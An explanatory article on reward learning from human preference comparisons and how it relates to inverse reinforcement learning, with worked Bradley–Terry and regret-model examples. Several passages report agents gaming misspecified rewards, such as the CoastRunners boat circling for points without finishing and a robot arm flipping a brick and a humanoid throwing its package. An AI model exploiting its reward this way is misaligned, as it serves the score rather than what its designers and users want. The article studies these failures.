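# Learning Reward Functions from Human Preferences, and How Far This Extends Inverse Reinforcement Learning

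## What a reward function does, and why people try to learn one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. A reward function is the rule that produces these numbers. In most systems a person writes the rule, such as a game's score or a formula based on a robot's speed and position.

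In reward learning, a neural network infers the reward function from information people provide. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which has been studied since about 2000, uses recordings of somebody doing the task. Preference-based reinforcement learning uses judgements about which of two pieces of behaviour is better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled it up to deep neural networks, and preference learning later became a routine stage in training chatbots, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback. Both approaches are meant to spare people from writing a reward function. How much of that work they save is less settled, and judging it requires knowing what the writing involves and how it goes wrong.

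### A robot arm and two bricks

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each attempt, or episode, lasts 150 steps of 50 milliseconds, or 7.5 seconds in total. At every step the agent receives a description of the current state: the angles and speeds of the arm's six joints and three fingers, the position and orientation of both bricks, and the distance from each brick to the point where the fingertips would meet. It responds with an action, which here is a set of nine numbers, one for the speed of each joint. The policy is the rule that maps each state to an action. Here it is a neural network, and training changes its weights. The resulting sequence of states and actions is called a trajectory.

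In the plainest version of the task, the reward is 1 at any step where one brick sits on the other and 0 at all other steps. The sum of the rewards over an episode is the return, and the return is what the agent learns to maximise. Most algorithms also discount it, multiplying each later reward by a further factor γ slightly below 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

so that a brick stacked early counts for a little more than a brick stacked late. Popov and colleagues took an average return above 100 as the mark of a policy that stacks reliably.

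The reward is the agent's only information about what the task is. The agent has no concept of bricks or towers, only of numbers that go up or down. In the standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto therefore advise designers to use the reward to specify what they want achieved and let the agent work out how to achieve it. A reward of 1 for a finished stack follows this advice because it specifies only the result.

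### A reward that almost never arrives

The 0-or-1 reward also produced no learning when Popov and colleagues used it to train the whole task. An untrained policy moves the arm more or less at random, and the learning algorithm can only reinforce actions that happened to earn a reward. Random movement practically never grasps a brick and then places it. The same reward was enough when they trained grasping alone, or stacking with the brick already in the gripper.

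Researchers call such a reward sparse. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) explains why sparse rewards are so hard to learn from. If the first reward comes only after N correct actions in a row, the chance of taking them all is the product of N separate probabilities, so the expected time to reach the reward grows exponentially with N. When each step offers two options and one is fatal, reaching it takes on the order of 2ᴺ steps.

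Their practical example is the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. To earn the first points, the player has to reach a key by climbing down a ladder, crossing by a rope, climbing down again, jumping over a skull and climbing up a third ladder. Random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps, which is about as rare as nineteen correct choices in a row in the two-option toy problem. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that DQN, the algorithm that made deep reinforcement learning famous on Atari games, still had a score of 0 after 200 million frames. *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that a different algorithm, A3C, consistently scored 0 after 72 hours and more than 200 million frames, and that its usual actions led to near-immediate death.

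In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) still list sparse, delayed and noisy rewards among the main limitations of methods that learn by trial and error without a model of their environment. A sparse reward that only signals success is at least hard to get wrong. Many roboticists use sparse rewards despite their limitations, according to *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026).

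### A reward for the wrong thing

The usual solution is a dense reward, one that gives a signal at most steps. Designers add rewards for intermediate progress, a practice known as reward shaping. Popov and colleagues gave a reward of 0.125 when the fingers were close to the first brick, 0.25 when the brick was at least three centimetres above the table, and 1 for the stack. With the reward for grasping alone, the arm slowly learned to grasp. Adding the reward for reaching sped this up but got the arm no further. The arm learned the full task only when they also added terms that rose smoothly as the hand neared the brick and as the brick neared its destination.

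They hit several failures along the way. One version of the reward encouraged a grip that was useless for stacking. Under another, the arm held on to the brick, because placing it would have ended the rewards for grasping before the reward for stacking began. Alex Irpan describes the best-known failure in his 2018 essay *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*. The lifting reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, so the policy tipped the brick over, which raised that face, instead of lifting it.

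A better reference point fixes that mistake. The boat race in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) is more troubling, since nobody had made an obvious mistake. In the game CoastRunners, players try to finish a race, but they score by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would be a good enough measure of racing. Their agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there, on fire and crashing into other boats, scoring on average 20 percent higher than human players. It never finished the race. More training would not have helped, because circling earned a higher score than racing. In the terms of DeepMind (2020), the rewards for hitting targets had changed the optimal policy, which shaping rewards can do unless they take a particular mathematical form.

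*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, by Booth, Knox and colleagues, gives reason to doubt that these cases are due to carelessness. Of the 24 reinforcement learning experts surveyed, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues then asked 30 experts to write a reward for a very small task. An agent on a grid, with food in one corner and water in another, should spend as many steps as possible well fed, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. In 53% of cases, the best behaviour under the resulting reward differed markedly from what the expert wanted.

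Booth and colleagues traced many of these errors to a misunderstanding of what a reward is. Experts graded each situation by how good it looked, but the algorithm adds the grades up. Suppose a designer gives 1 point for being fed and not thirsty, 0.9 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 0 for being thirsty. These grades look defensible, but an agent that walks between food and water earns no points for several steps every time it gets thirsty. An agent that stands at the water and drinks for the whole episode will collect more points, even though it never eats.

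This also happens outside toy grids. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues applied eight simple sanity checks to published reward functions for self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them.

Shaping can make agents succeed much more often, though they may still usually fail at harder tasks. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) tested rewards on twelve simulated tabletop tasks for robots. Agents rewarded only for success succeeded 17% of the time, and dense rewards written by people raised this to 74%. On four harder tasks for a humanoid robot, such as pushing a package to a target, agents trained with human-designed rewards succeeded only 8% of the time.

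The same experiments also tested an alternative to reward learning, in which language models write the reward code. Two such systems reached 87% and 90% on the tabletop tasks, ahead of the human designers. But one of them, Eureka, wrote a reward that led the humanoid to deliver its package by throwing it. In Lee and colleagues' own system, a model reviews videos of the behaviour and revises the code, which reduces such failures. Lee and colleagues prefer code to learned reward models because large networks take a lot of compute to run inside fast simulators and are hard to correct when they go wrong. Anyone arguing for learning rewards from people now has to compare that approach with reward code written by language models as well as by human programmers.

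### What people can supply instead

A demonstration is a recording of a person or an expert system doing the task, and it need not replace the reward. Salimans and Chen solved the exploration problem in *Montezuma's Revenge* with a single recorded game. They started the agent just before the end of the recording, where success was a few moves away, and moved the starting point earlier as the agent improved. The trained agent scored 74,500 points, compared with 71,500 in the demonstration. This method helps when rewards are sparse, but it would not help with the boat in the lagoon, because the agent is still rewarded with the game's own score.

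Imitation learning drops the reward and trains a policy to copy the demonstrator's behaviour. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, trains the policy to predict the demonstrator's next action from what the demonstrator saw. OpenAI suggested imitation as one remedy for the problem in CoastRunners, since nearly all human players try to finish the race. The weakness is that the policy doesn't learn what the actions were for. If a cloned driving policy drifts towards the verge, where the human never went, it has no example to follow.

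IRL tries to infer from demonstrations a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour is good. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then train a policy on that reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who formulated the problem for machine learning in 2000, argued that a reward is often a far more compact description of behaviour than a policy, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts. Driving is the standard example. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) points out that a reward for good driving is difficult to write, while examples of good driving are plentiful and already reflect the rules one would want to encode. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the problem as ill-posed because many different rewards explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward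 of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, since it makes all behaviours equally good.

Demonstrations, whether used for imitation or IRL, require somebody who can do the task. Such people are easy to find for driving, but Christiano and colleagues noted that people may be unable to demonstrate a task for a simulated robot with many joints and a body unlike a human one. A comparison only requires somebody who can recognise good behaviour, since the person watches two short clips and says which is better. Few people could control the joints of a one-legged robot through a backflip, but most can tell which of two attempts looks more like one. Some familiarity with the task still helps. Before judging clips of Atari games, the contractors in the 2017 experiments had instructions to play the game themselves for five minutes.

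Leike, Krueger and colleagues explicitly assume in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. If so, people can train agents to do things they cannot do themselves, whereas an agent that imitates a demonstrator typically does not get far beyond the demonstrator's level. The paper acknowledges exceptions, such as tasks with a yes-or-no output, where checking the answer may be as hard as finding it.

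### The claim to be tested

Irpan's essay is mostly a catalogue of reinforcement learning's failures, but it suggests learning reward functions as one way out. Machine learning is supposed to use data to find things better than human design, he argued, so if rewards are so hard to design, it could learn those too. Earlier work had already shown that demonstrations and human ratings can define a reward implicitly. He added that in the 2017 preferences paper, the reward the network inferred from people's judgements was "actually better-shaped for learning" than the one programmed by hand.

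On a set of simulated robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues' method did slightly better with 1,400 comparisons than reinforcement learning did with the true reward. They guessed that this happened because "the learned reward function is slightly better shaped". The labels for these comparisons were synthetic, generated by a program that consulted the task's true reward rather than by people. Human labellers did seem to help on two other tasks, a four-legged robot and a driving game, where they favoured useful intermediate behaviour.

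There is also a tension inside Irpan's own argument. Elsewhere in the essay he warns that any shaping brings a chance of optimising the wrong objective. A learned reward that is better shaped is still a shaped reward, and a policy may find the equivalent of the lagoon in it. So his remark is best taken as a hypothesis, and it leaves three things to find out:

1. Does a learned reward credit partial progress, and if so, what in the training makes it do that?
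2. Does it beat a hand-written reward, on which tasks, and with whose labels?
3. Does adding demonstrations to comparisons remove the need to write a reward, or does some of the writing survive in another form?

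## How comparisons are turned into a reward function

An agent needs a reward at every step, but a comparison records only that a person liked one clip better than another. To get rewards from comparisons, Christiano and colleagues trained two neural networks in parallel, a policy and a reward model. The reward model takes the agent's observation and action at a single step and predicts the reward for that step.

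### The training loop

Training consists of three processes:

1. The policy controls the robot or plays the game. The reward model scores each step, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the sum of these scores.
2. A program cuts clips of one to two seconds from the agent's behaviour and shows a person two of them. The person picks one, declares a tie or answers "can't tell".
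3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model to fit the answers collected so far, leaving out the "can't tell" ones.

All three processes run at the same time. The agent keeps practising while people watch clips, and the policy switches to each updated reward model as soon as it is ready. The reward therefore changes while the policy is learning from it, which many reinforcement learning algorithms handle poorly. Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradient methods, which had worked with changing rewards in earlier research. They used TRPO for the simulated robots and A2C for the Atari games.

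People label comparisons most often at the start of training. In the robot experiments, a quarter of the comparisons showed an untrained policy, and the labelling rate then fell to half its initial level after two million steps. Labelling continued throughout training because an improving policy reaches situations that no earlier clip showed. Reward models trained only on early clips did worse.

Christiano and colleagues also took care that the agent could learn the task only from the answers. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen. They also kept episodes from ending when a robot fell over, because an early ending would have revealed something about the goal.

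### What earlier methods could do

Learning from comparisons was several years old by 2017. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, tested it on a robot in a maze and on a pair of interacting robots. The robot showed a complete run, an expert said whether it was better than the best run so far, and the algorithm used the answer to find a better policy. They were motivated by swarm robotics, where the goal concerns the whole swarm and nobody knows what reward to give a single robot.

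In their follow-up, *APRIL* (2012), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag grouped the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters and described each run by the fraction of time it spent in each cluster. The value of a run was a weighted sum of these fractions, so the algorithm only had to learn the weights. On two small simulated problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and choosing drug doses for a cancer patient, about 15 rankings from a program standing in for the expert were enough to match IRL. IRL needed only about seven rounds on the first problem and two on the second, but it started from an expert's demonstration.

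Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, replaced complete runs with short clips, which are easier to judge. They assumed that the expert, again a program, had an ideal policy and preferred the clip that looked more like it. Their algorithm inferred that policy directly, as 12 to 100 weights on hand-coded features. Both clips had to start from the same state, so the method required a simulator that could be set to any state.

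By 2014, the number of answers needed had become very small. In *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014), the system needed an average of two to balance a pole on a cart and 15 to keep a simulated bicycle upright. A real Nao humanoid robot learned to reach a target pose after 10 answers when the task had 13 possible states, and after 24 when it had 20.

So few comparisons were enough because there was little to learn. In the pole task, the value of a run depended on nine weights. The reward model that Christiano and colleagues used for robots has more than four thousand weights between its two hidden layers alone, and the one for Atari takes raw images as input. With these larger models, nobody has to decide in advance which features of the behaviour matter. Christiano and colleagues took the overall loop from Akrour's group and the short clips from Wilson's, but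 dropped the requirement that both clips start from the same state. They collected roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group, using less than ten times as much human time.

### From answers to step rewards

To learn from an answer, the algorithm needs a formula that connects it to the predicted rewards. Let R_A be the sum of the predicted rewards over the steps of clip A, and R_B the same sum for clip B. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives the probability that a person prefers A:

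P(A preferred) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)))

The probability that A is preferred depends only on the difference between the sums. It is one half when the sums are equal and approaches 1 as A's sum increases relative to the other. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

The formula assumes that people judge a clip by adding up the rewards in it, with those at the start counting as much as those at the end. A rival model assumes that they judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour.

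Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is

loss = −[μ_A ln P(A preferred) + μ_B ln P(B preferred)]

Here μ_A is 1 and μ_B is 0 if the person chose A, the values are swapped if the person chose B, and both are 0.5 for a tie. The loss is small when the model gave a high probability to the person's choice.

Suppose each clip has three steps. The reward model currently gives clip A the rewards 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, which add up to 1.0, and clip B the rewards 0.1, 0 and −0.1, which add up to 0. The difference is 1, so P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.731. If the person chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.731 = 0.313.

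Now treat each step's reward as a number that training can adjust freely. The derivative of the loss is −(1 − 0.731) = −0.269 for every step of A and +0.269 for every step of B. A gradient step of size 0.1 therefore raises each reward in A by 0.027 and lowers each reward in B by the same amount:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A before | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 1.000 |
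| Clip A after | 0.227 | 0.527 | 0.327 | 1.081 |
| Clip B before | 0.100 | 0.000 | −0.100 | 0.000 |
| Clip B after | 0.073 | −0.027 | −0.127 | −0.081 |

The probability that the person prefers A rises to 0.762. If the person had chosen B, the loss would have been 1.313 and each reward would have moved in the opposite direction by 0.073, since an answer changes the model more when the model had given it a lower probability.

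A single comparison spreads credit evenly over a clip, so every step of clip A received the same increase in reward. The person may have chosen A because of one moment, such as the robot's foot leaving the ground, but the label doesn't record which one.

Separating the useful steps from the rest takes several comparisons with overlapping content. For example, a robot arm might be able to grip a brick, wave about or stay still in each step, with all three actions starting at a reward of 0. In the first comparison, a clip with one step of gripping and one of waving beats a clip with two steps of staying still. The same gradient step raises gripping and waving to 0.05 each and lowers staying still to −0.10. In the second comparison, gripping and then staying still beats waving and then staying still. Staying still appears once on each side and cancels out, so gripping rises to 0.10 and waving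 falls back to 0. Gripping now has the highest reward, although nobody judged it on its own. Waving ranks above staying still even though it is no more useful, and further comparisons would have to correct that.

In a real reward model, one network computes all the step rewards, so a change to its weights also changes the reward for similar-looking steps in clips that nobody has judged. This is how people could train an agent while judging less than 1% of its experience. For the same reason, the network can also assign reward to steps that merely look like progress.

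### Wrong answers and arbitrary scales

People press the wrong key or misread a clip, even when one clip is clearly better. The Bradley–Terry formula allows for mistakes between similar clips but gives them almost no probability when the gap in summed reward is large. If the sums differ by 10 and the person picks the clip with the lower sum, the loss is about 10, so a single mistake can distort the reward model.

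Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) implements this by replacing the predicted probability P with 0.9P + 0.05, so no answer has a predicted probability below 5% and the loss from one comparison cannot exceed about 3. Half of all random answers are right by chance, so the assumption implies an error rate of 5%, at the low end of the 5 to 10% that Ibarz and colleagues measured among their contractors. Errors at that level made little difference in most games but substantially hurt performance in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

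Comparisons also do not determine the level of the reward. Adding 5 to every step reward in the example above would add 15 to both sums and leave every prediction unchanged. The scale is arbitrary too, in that doubling every reward does not change which behaviour is best. But reinforcement learning algorithms are sensitive to the size of the rewards they receive, so Christiano and colleagues shifted the predicted rewards to an average of zero and rescaled them to a standard deviation of 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari.

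A few thousand comparisons are also a small training set for a neural network, which may memorise them instead of generalising. To limit this, Christiano and colleagues penalised large weights and held back part of the data to check for overfitting. They also trained an ensemble, usually of three reward models, each on its own random sample of the comparisons, and averaged their normalised outputs to get the reward.

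### Choosing which clips to show

The program also used the ensemble to choose which pairs of clips people would see. For every pair to be shown, it drew ten candidate pairs, used each reward model to predict the person's answer, and kept the pairs on which the predictions differed most. An answer is unlikely to improve the models much where they already agree.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) uses a more exact measure, the expected information gain. It equals the uncertainty of the averaged prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual models' predictions. If one model gives clip A a 90% chance of being preferred and another gives it 10%, the average is 50% and the expected gain is about 0.53 bits. If both models give it 50%, as they might for two nearly identical clips, the average is also 50%, but the expected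 gain is zero because the predictions are the same.

Choosing questions carefully, rather than at random, has had mixed results in experiments. Wilson and colleagues found that 50 well-chosen questions did as well as more than 500 random ones in the car problem, but choosing the questions barely helped on two of their other three tasks. Christiano and colleagues found that their method of choosing questions made performance worse on some tasks, and they called it a crude approximation. Ibarz and colleagues found that it did no better than random choice on Atari and slowed down training, so they dropped the ensemble and picked clips at random. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) found that selecting uncertain pairs helped a simulated four-legged robot learn to walk but brought no extra gain on two simpler robots.

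One possible reason is that the most informative pairs for a model can be bad questions for a person. In *SENIOR*, Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) note that a clip in which the robot hardly moves may score high on uncertainty, yet it shows little about the task and is easy to misjudge. They select pairs in which the robot visibly moves, and moves in different directions. They added this selection method to PEBBLE, along with a bonus for exploring states that resemble preferred ones. Together, the two changes raised PEBBLE's average success on six simulated manipulation tasks from 53% to 86%, and another method's from 54% to 97%.

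However, a program answered all the questions in those simulations. No pair was hard for it to judge, so the gains cannot have come from making the questions easier for people. One possible explanation is that clips with more movement contain more of the task.

### Clip length, and comparisons against scores

Christiano and colleagues tried several variations on their method, using a program to answer the comparisons. On the robot tasks, replacing clips with single frames made learning much worse for the same number of comparisons. Longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame, as one would expect if one answer has to cover more steps.

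The best clip length depends on how long people take to answer. With very short clips, people spent most of the time working out what they were looking at. Beyond a certain length, response time grew in proportion to clip length. Christiano and colleagues aimed for the shortest clips in this proportional range, which were one to two seconds long. Lee, Smith and Abbeel also got better results from longer clips than from single steps.

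Another variation replaced comparisons with numerical scores. The program reported the true total reward of each clip, and the reward model learned to predict that number. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, even though the scores were accurate. Christiano and colleagues think this is probably because rewards in these tasks vary widely in size, which makes the exact numbers hard to predict. On Atari, where they had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither kind of label was consistently better. Comparisons would presumably have a larger advantage with real people, since Christiano and colleagues found that people were much more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them.

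Comparisons lose information that scores contain. In an example from Ibarz and colleagues, a clip worth 10 points gets the same label whether it loses to a clip worth 11 or one worth 100. The reward model can learn that the 100-point clip is much better only if other comparisons happen to connect the two through clips of intermediate value. In their experiments on the submarine game *Seaquest*, the reward models failed to capture how much more the game rewards bringing divers to the surface than shooting enemies.

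Games with sparse rewards cause a related problem when a program labels the comparisons. In most pairs, neither clip earns any reward, so the program records a tie, and the reward model has few informative labels to learn from.

### What the labels cost

The contractors took three to five seconds for an average comparison. The experiments with human labels used 700 comparisons for most robot tasks and 5,500 for each Atari game, and the labelling took between 30 minutes and five hours. Christiano and colleagues priced about 5,000 labels at $36, assuming five hours of work at the US minimum wage. One Atari run took about a day on a rented machine with a single graphics processor, which cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns, because labour and computing already cost about the same.

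That conclusion depends on cheap labour and cheap practice. Ibarz and colleagues assumed a slower rate of 750 labels an hour, so their full schedule of 6,800 labels would take about nine hours. They considered comparisons an inefficient way to learn from people, because each one provides at most one bit of information, which amounts to a few hundred bits an hour. Labelling also costs more if the judge has to be an expert, or if somebody wants to try twenty versions of a task. Zhou and Biyik say that asking a person thousands of questions to train one reward model is often impractical.

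### Getting by with fewer labels

PEBBLE is the best-known attempt to reduce the number of comparisons, and it changes two parts of the 2017 method. The first is the start of training, when an untrained robot twitches at random and its clips give a person little to choose between. PEBBLE lets the robot practise for 10,000 steps before anyone sees a clip. During this period, the reward is the distance between the robot's current state and similar states it has already visited, which encourages it to try new things. The first clips people see then show more varied behaviour.

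PEBBLE also reuses old experience. The policy gradient methods used in 2017 learn from recent behaviour and then discard it, so they need a lot of practice, and people have to supervise all of it. PEBBLE instead uses the soft actor-critic (SAC) algorithm, which stores past steps and learns from them repeatedly. The stored rewards go out of date whenever the reward model changes, so PEBBLE recalculates all of them after each update. On the four-legged robot, recalculating the rewards improved results considerably, and the initial practice improved them further.

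With 1,400 synthetic labels, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward in three walking and running tasks. Lee and colleagues also re-implemented the 2017 method with PPO, a newer policy gradient algorithm, but even with 2,100 labels it fell short of PPO trained on the true reward. With human labels, they taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip in 50 comparisons, compared with 900 in 2017. These two counts are only loosely comparable because the groups used different simulation suites. In both cases, the judges were the researchers themselves, who knew exactly what they wanted to see.

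Work from 2025 and 2026 still builds on PEBBLE. SENIOR extends it, and *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), which trains reward models on ratings of behaviour, uses PEBBLE's reinforcement learning set-up. Both generate their labels in simulation from the task's true reward. The field therefore has good evidence about how many correct answers a reward model needs, but much less about how many it needs when the answers come from people, who get tired and make mistakes.

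Other recent work replaces the human judges. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a vision-language model, which interprets both images and text, compares scenes from a simulated robot arm's attempts. Labelling every pair is impractical even for a machine, since 1,000 clips form 499,500 pairs. The model therefore also ranks groups of clips, and a ranking of five clips gives the order within ten pairs.

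*MAPL* (2026) applies the same idea to legged robots, which have to do several things well at once. It combines pretrained models that evaluate separate aspects of the movement, including how closely the robot follows the requested speed, how stable it is and how smoothly it moves. This reduces reliance on a hand-written reward, but the designers still have to decide which aspects to evaluate.

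## Why a learned reward can pay for partial progress

Christiano and colleagues suggested that a learned reward might be better shaped than the true one because reward learning "assigns positive rewards to all behaviors that are typically followed by high reward". If a simulated robot usually leans forward before it runs, leaning forward would earn some reward too, and the agent would get a useful signal earlier. They did not test this explanation. A theorem from 1999 and several papers since 2022 make the idea more precise and show how such a reward can fail.

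### Shaping that cannot change the best policy

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recalls an agent that, like the boat in CoastRunners, collected extra rewards without finishing its task. The agent rode a simulated bicycle and earned a reward for riding towards a goal. It received no penalty for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which gives every state a number. For the bicycle, the number could rise as the goal gets closer. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the original reward plus

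γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Moving to a state with a higher potential earns extra reward, and moving back costs the same amount again.

Over a whole trajectory, most of these extras cancel out. Without discounting (γ = 1), three moves through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃ add

(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + (Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The total added reward depends only on the first and last states, so a path that returns to its starting state adds nothing. If Φ is 0 wherever an episode can end, all complete episodes from the same starting state gain the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the policy that was best before is still best. With discounting, the factor γ in the formula produces the same cancellation.

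Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, adding any other kind of reward may make a worse policy optimal. The points for hitting targets in CoastRunners fail the condition because the boat could earn them again on every lap.

The theorem allows any potential, but some help much more than others. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that the distance to the goal works well in grid worlds, but that such potentials only suit simple goal-reaching tasks and have to be designed by someone. Ng and his co-authors suggested a more general choice, the optimal value function V*, where V*(s) is the return an agent can expect from state s if it acts optimally. With Φ = V*, the immediate reward already reflects all the later consequences of an action, so the agent no longer has to work them out.

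Calculating V* amounts to solving the task, but a person watching a clip may have a rough sense of it. A viewer can see that a robot arm hovering over the brick is better placed than one that has drifted away, even if neither has earned any reward yet. If people use this sense when they compare clips, their answers contain information about V*, and a reward model could learn it.

### Two models of what people compare

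The Bradley–Terry formula, as Christiano and colleagues applied it, counts only the rewards within each clip. Researchers call the sum of these rewards the partial return because the clip is only part of a trajectory.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge how far each clip departs from the best possible behaviour. Their measure uses the optimal advantage of each action. When chance plays no role in what happens next, this is

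A*(s, a) = r + V*(s′) − V*(s)

where r is the reward for taking action a in state s, and s′ is the state it leads to. The best available action has an advantage of 0, and every worse action has a negative one. The regret of a clip is the sum of its advantages with the sign reversed, so a clip with no mistakes has a regret of 0. The formula for the answers keeps its logistic form:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret_B − regret_A)))

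Adding up the advantages over a clip cancels the values of the states in between, as in the shaping theorem. The sum is the reward within the clip, plus the value of the state where it ends, minus the value of the state where it starts. So under the regret model, people judge a clip partly by where it starts and where it leads.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car speeds towards the wall, and the clip stops just before the crash. In the second, the car escapes a likely crash but scrapes the wall and loses some reward. Partial return favours the first clip because nothing bad has happened yet, while the regret model favours the second.

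The two models also treat luck differently. Buying a lottery ticket that happens to win has a high partial return, but it was still a poor decision, and the regret model counts it as one. The models make identical predictions when no luck is involved and both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the episode. Their predictions differ because people usually judge clips of a second or two, which stop before the outcome is known.

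The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour, which is less plausible the less they know about the task. It also assumes that they favour good decisions over good outcomes. Knox and his co-authors suspect that people can do either, depending on their training and how the question is asked.

### Two steps in a corridor

The choice of model makes a difference for an agent in a corridor, a row of cells with the goal at one end. Each time step, including one spent waiting, gives a reward of −1, and the episode ends at the goal. The best possible return from a cell n steps from the goal, V*, is −n, so V* rises by 1 with each step forward, falls by 1 with each step back, and stays the same when the agent waits.

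| Action | Reward | Change in V* | Optimal advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step forward | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Wait | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Step back | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Clip A shows two steps forward and clip B shows two steps back. Both have a total reward of −2, so the partial return model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. The advantages add up to 0 for clip A and −4 for clip B, so the regret model predicts that a person will choose A with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻⁴), or about 98%.

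For an agent that has to learn the task, the optimal advantage is a far more useful reward than the original. Under the original reward, every move gets the same penalty, so the agent learns that forward is better only after it has reached the goal by chance. Under the optimal advantage, a forward step earns 0 and a backward step earns −2 from the first move, however far away the goal is.

### The evidence on how people choose

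Knox's group tested the two models on workers from the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers watched a delivery van on a grid of 10 by 10 cells. Reaching the destination earned 50 points and hitting a sheep lost 50, and either one ended the episode. Each move lost 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick road, while a coin added 1 point and a roadblock subtracted 1. The workers read the rules, with the points expressed as dollars, and practised driving the van. Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips.

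The researchers discarded the answers of workers who failed a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people. They then measured how well each model predicted the answers, using the cross-entropy loss:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

The regret model fits better than the partial return model, but neither fits closely. These losses correspond to a probability of about 57% for a typical answer under the regret model and 54% under the partial return model.

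A second analysis gives more direct evidence that people look beyond the reward in the clip. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, the change in V* still had a rank correlation of at least 0.3 with people's choices.

The choice of model also affected the learned policies. When the researchers split the answers into training sets of about 18 to 90, reward learning with the regret model produced a near-optimal policy more often. With about 180 answers or more, both models always produced one, although the regret model usually still scored slightly higher.

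Some details of the design worked against the regret model. The researchers chose a task in which bad behaviour was easy to spot but the best route was hard to find, so people could not always recognise the best clip. They also collected a second batch of comparisons purely to help the partial return model, which had done worse than a random policy without it. However, this was one small task with no randomness, and the workers had learned its reward function beforehand. Nobody can teach labellers the right reward function in the cases where people would most want to learn one from preferences.

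The regret model is also harder to use. It needs V* to predict an answer, and V* changes with every adjustment to the reward model, so an exact method would have to solve the whole task again at each training step. Knox and his co-authors avoided this by estimating V* from a set of policies prepared in advance, for rewards that were weighted sums of known features. The partial return model remains much simpler to use with large neural networks.

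### Learning the advantage by accident

Most researchers therefore train with the partial return formula, even though people may not follow it. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when the formula assumes partial return but people's answers reflect regret.

Both models add up one number per step and compare the sums. They differ only in whether that number is a reward or an advantage, and the training procedure doesn't determine which it is. The network learns the numbers that best predict people's choices. If people choose by regret, those numbers are the optimal advantages, but the researcher calls the result a reward model and trains a policy to maximise its output.

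This mistake is fairly harmless, at least if the network learns the advantages exactly. In every state, the best actions then earn 0 and all others earn less, so the highest possible return is 0. A policy can reach it only by choosing a best action every time, which is also optimal under the true reward. This holds for any discount factor.

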